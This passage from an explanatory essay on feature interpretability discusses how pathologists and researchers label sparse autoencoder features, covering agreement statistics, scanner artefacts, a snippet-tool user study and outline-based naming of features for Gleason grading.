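$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over images, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected if everyone chose at random with the same overall frequencies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* makes a similar correction to disagreement, as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, with $D_o$ the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle images that some raters left unlabelled.

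| Classes to choose from | Images | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine colorectal tissue types | Real | 0.75 | |
| Nine colorectal tissue types | Synthetic, one class each | 0.31 | |
| Nine colorectal tissue types | Atlas | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Five cancers, gland cancers merged | Atlas | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Five cancers, all separate | Atlas | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Eight cancers, gland cancers merged | Atlas | 0.30 | 0.30 |
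| Eleven cancers, gland cancers merged | Atlas | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers, all separate | Atlas | 0.11 | 0.24 |

If raters used nine classes equally often, chance agreement would be 11 percent. A kappa of 0.75 would then mean that two pathologists agree on 78 percent of images, and 0.31 would mean 39 percent. With eleven classes used equally often, a kappa of 0.11 would mean agreement on 19 percent.

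The drop from 0.82 to 0.59 seems to come entirely from asking pathologists to tell colon cancer from rectal cancer, since these are the only gland cancers in the five-cancer set. The two look much alike under a microscope, and a small image may not be enough to distinguish them, so the tiles don't justify a feature label that names only one.

Agreement also varied with the tissue. Fat, lymphocytes, normal bowel lining and tumour were recognisable even in the synthetic images for single classes. Pathologists often confused smooth muscle with the connective tissue around tumours, probably because both stain pink and contain long, thin cells. A single pathologist's label of "smooth muscle" is therefore less reliable than a label of "fat".

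Gustav and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of how consistently pathologists interpret a feature, not as proof that the interpretation is right. Four pathologists could all write "lymphocytes" for a feature whose weaker activations have nothing to do with lymphocytes. Low agreement is more informative, because at most one of several incompatible labels can be correct.

### Known categories and artefacts

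Someone who sorts tissue into set categories every day will tend to see those categories in a feature's examples. Formal scoring can make this worse. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) have a program describe the tissue patterns behind a classifier's predictions, then use a language model to compare its text with descriptions that pathologists curated. For one type of breast cancer, about half of the program's findings appeared in the reference, and the program found 55 percent of what the reference listed. Lazard and colleagues mark any finding missing from the reference as hallucinated. Many of these findings may be wrong, but a real pattern that no pathologist had listed would get the same mark, even though the method is meant to suggest new hypotheses.

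A feature that has no existing name can be labelled by describing its appearance, as Tsuzuki did with "dense connective tissue without cancer cells". Another pathologist could look for that appearance on new slides. If Tsuzuki had had to choose a Gleason pattern, the label would not have recorded this finding.

Artefacts are harder to notice. Laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and foundation models pick up these differences along with the biology. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for features that track these differences in a model of prostate tissue. They used 8,141 tissue samples, each with a matched pair of images from two scanning set-ups. Since both images show the same tissue, a feature that differs consistently between them must be responding to the set-up. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the set-up from the features,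 then used its weights to find the features that contributed most to the prediction. Setting these features to zero improved predictions of relapse on images from other set-ups.

A pathologist who sees only the top tiles could easily give a biological name to a feature that responds to a technical artefact. If the top ten tiles all come from one scanner and also show inflamed tissue, "inflammation" is the obvious label. Pathologists have good reason to look past differences in colour between laboratories, but this habit would make them more likely to miss the artefact. They do catch coarse artefacts. Witte and colleagues describe an earlier system, ProtoMIL, in which experts identified features for ink marks and staining faults so that the classifier could ignore them. Showing the labeller which hospital, scanner and patient each tile came from, and using no more than one tile per patient,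 would help with subtler artefacts.

### What researchers did with the top examples of a text classifier

Most studies of expert labelling report the labels but not how people arrived at them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* gives some detail on the process for a model that sorts news articles into four topics. Five doctoral students who research interpretability each spent 30 minutes with a tool that shows a feature's strongest examples as short snippets. They could also type in their own text to see whether the feature fired. The students aren't professionals who maintain such classifiers. The study shows what difficulties they had, but it didn't score their interpretations, so their accuracy is unknown.

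The main obstacle was the cropping. Several students couldn't tell from the snippets what a feature represented and asked to see whole articles. Students also tried to test their guesses by copying snippets into the test box. Words outside a snippet had sometimes contributed to its activation, so the copied text didn't always reproduce it and a correct guess could look wrong.

Cropping also hid the cause of the model's errors. Some features fired mostly on articles the model had misclassified. The snippets made the model's choice look reasonable, but without the full article the students couldn't tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. Most of them also wanted to see every feature active on a given text, as someone trying to explain a puzzling prediction naturally would.

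By default the tool shows only the strongest examples, so users don't see the broader range of the nuclear-weapons feature described earlier. They also don't see that a Space Shuttle feature fires weakly on mentions of *Star Trek* fans and on the word "shuttled" in a passage about buying food.

### Naming features from outlines

Experts can also mark what they see on whole samples without knowing anything about the features, and a computer then matches their marks to the features. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) did this for prostate cancer in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies, then used a public collection of small tissue samples, called cores, in which three pathologists per core had outlined nine kinds of structure.

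A second round of training on 812 of these cores connected features to structures. For each small patch of tissue, the system had to predict what fraction of the three readers had marked a given structure there, using as few features as possible. The fraction preserved disagreement between readers that an ordinary label would have hidden. The features the system kept for a structure were labelled with that structure's name. Three of the nine structures were too rare to use. The other six were used to label 69 features, some with more than one name.

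To check the names, Zafeiriou and colleagues used 203 cores that they had held back. If $a_i$ is a feature's activation at patch $i$ and $v_i$ is the fraction of readers who marked the structure there, the feature's *lift* for that structure is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_i a_i v_i \,/\, \sum_i a_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i}$$

with $N$ the number of patches. A lift of 3 means that the structure is three times as common where the feature fires, weighted by activation, as in the tissue overall. The calculation covers every activation, weak ones included. A name passes if the feature has a higher lift for its own structure than for any other. The table also gives the AUC for a map that adds up all the features with one name, based on cores from readers whose outlines hadn't helped to choose the features.

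| Structure | Features | Names that passed | AUC of the combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 16 | 0.92 |
| Cribriform glands (sieve-like) | 24 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Cords of cells | 15 | 14 | 0.95 |
| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead cells inside a tumour) | 5 | 1 | 0.72 |

In total, 64 of the 89 feature-name pairings passed. The row for solid groups shows why each feature needs its own check. The combined map finds solid groups very well, yet only three of its 12 features are most closely tied to them. Solid groups and cords often occur together in the readers' outlines and share most of their features, so a good map can include many features with doubtful names.

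The researchers then tested whether the named features affect the grade. A separate network reads all 2,048 features and predicts the Gleason pattern at each point. They set the named features for one pattern to zero, and for comparison removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, equal in number and in how often they fire. These are the results on 100 slides:

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in predictions of that pattern | Range for the random sets |
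|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −54% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −88% | −15% to +31% |

On all 506 test slides, the losses were 98, 49 and 90 percent. In Sharma's aircraft classifier, by contrast, removing one well-labelled feature at a time changed almost nothing. The two results are compatible if several features carry the same evidence, because the pathology study always removed features in groups. Removing only the smallest group, the five comedonecrosis features, eliminated 65 percent of the pattern 5 predictions.

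The comparison with random sets is a little generous. The researchers matched the sets on how often their features fire, but not on how strongly. The 69 named features are 3 percent of the dictionary and carry a median of 42 percent of the activation in tumour tissue, so removing them takes away much more of what the network reads. A better sign that the names are apt is the direction of a side effect. Removing the features for well-formed glands, the mark of pattern 3, raised predictions of pattern 4 by 52 percent, far more than any random set did. (Predictions of pattern 5 rose by 19 percent, which is within the range for random sets.)

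This evidence is stronger than anything a pathologist can get from ten tiles, because it covers tissue where a feature is inactive as well as tissue where it is active, and it includes the feature's effect on the output. But it takes much more expert work. The 812 cores needed 2,436 sets of expert outlines, whereas ten tiles for each of 69 features would give one person 690 small images to look at. Zafeiriou and colleagues could use existing outlines, which many specialities don't have.

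The second round of training also adjusted the autoencoder, so the features partly came to fit the names. The study therefore shows that one can build a grading system with meaningful features, but not what the original features meant. The names also held less well on slides from one of three scanners, where the named features' share of the activation in tumour tissue fell from 38 to 31 percent. The system's agreement with one pathologist fell from 0.80 to 0.66 on weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily.

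Outlines can be used to name only features that match structures the readers already knew to draw, and 1,979 features remain unnamed. Some of these contribute to the predictions, because about half of the pattern 4 predictions remained after every feature named for that pattern was removed. Part of the remaining evidence may come from *glomeruloid glands*, a pattern 4 structure that was too rare in the outlines to have features named for it. Nobody has a list of candidates for the rest, and looking at the tiles that activate the features most strongly is still the obvious way to start one.
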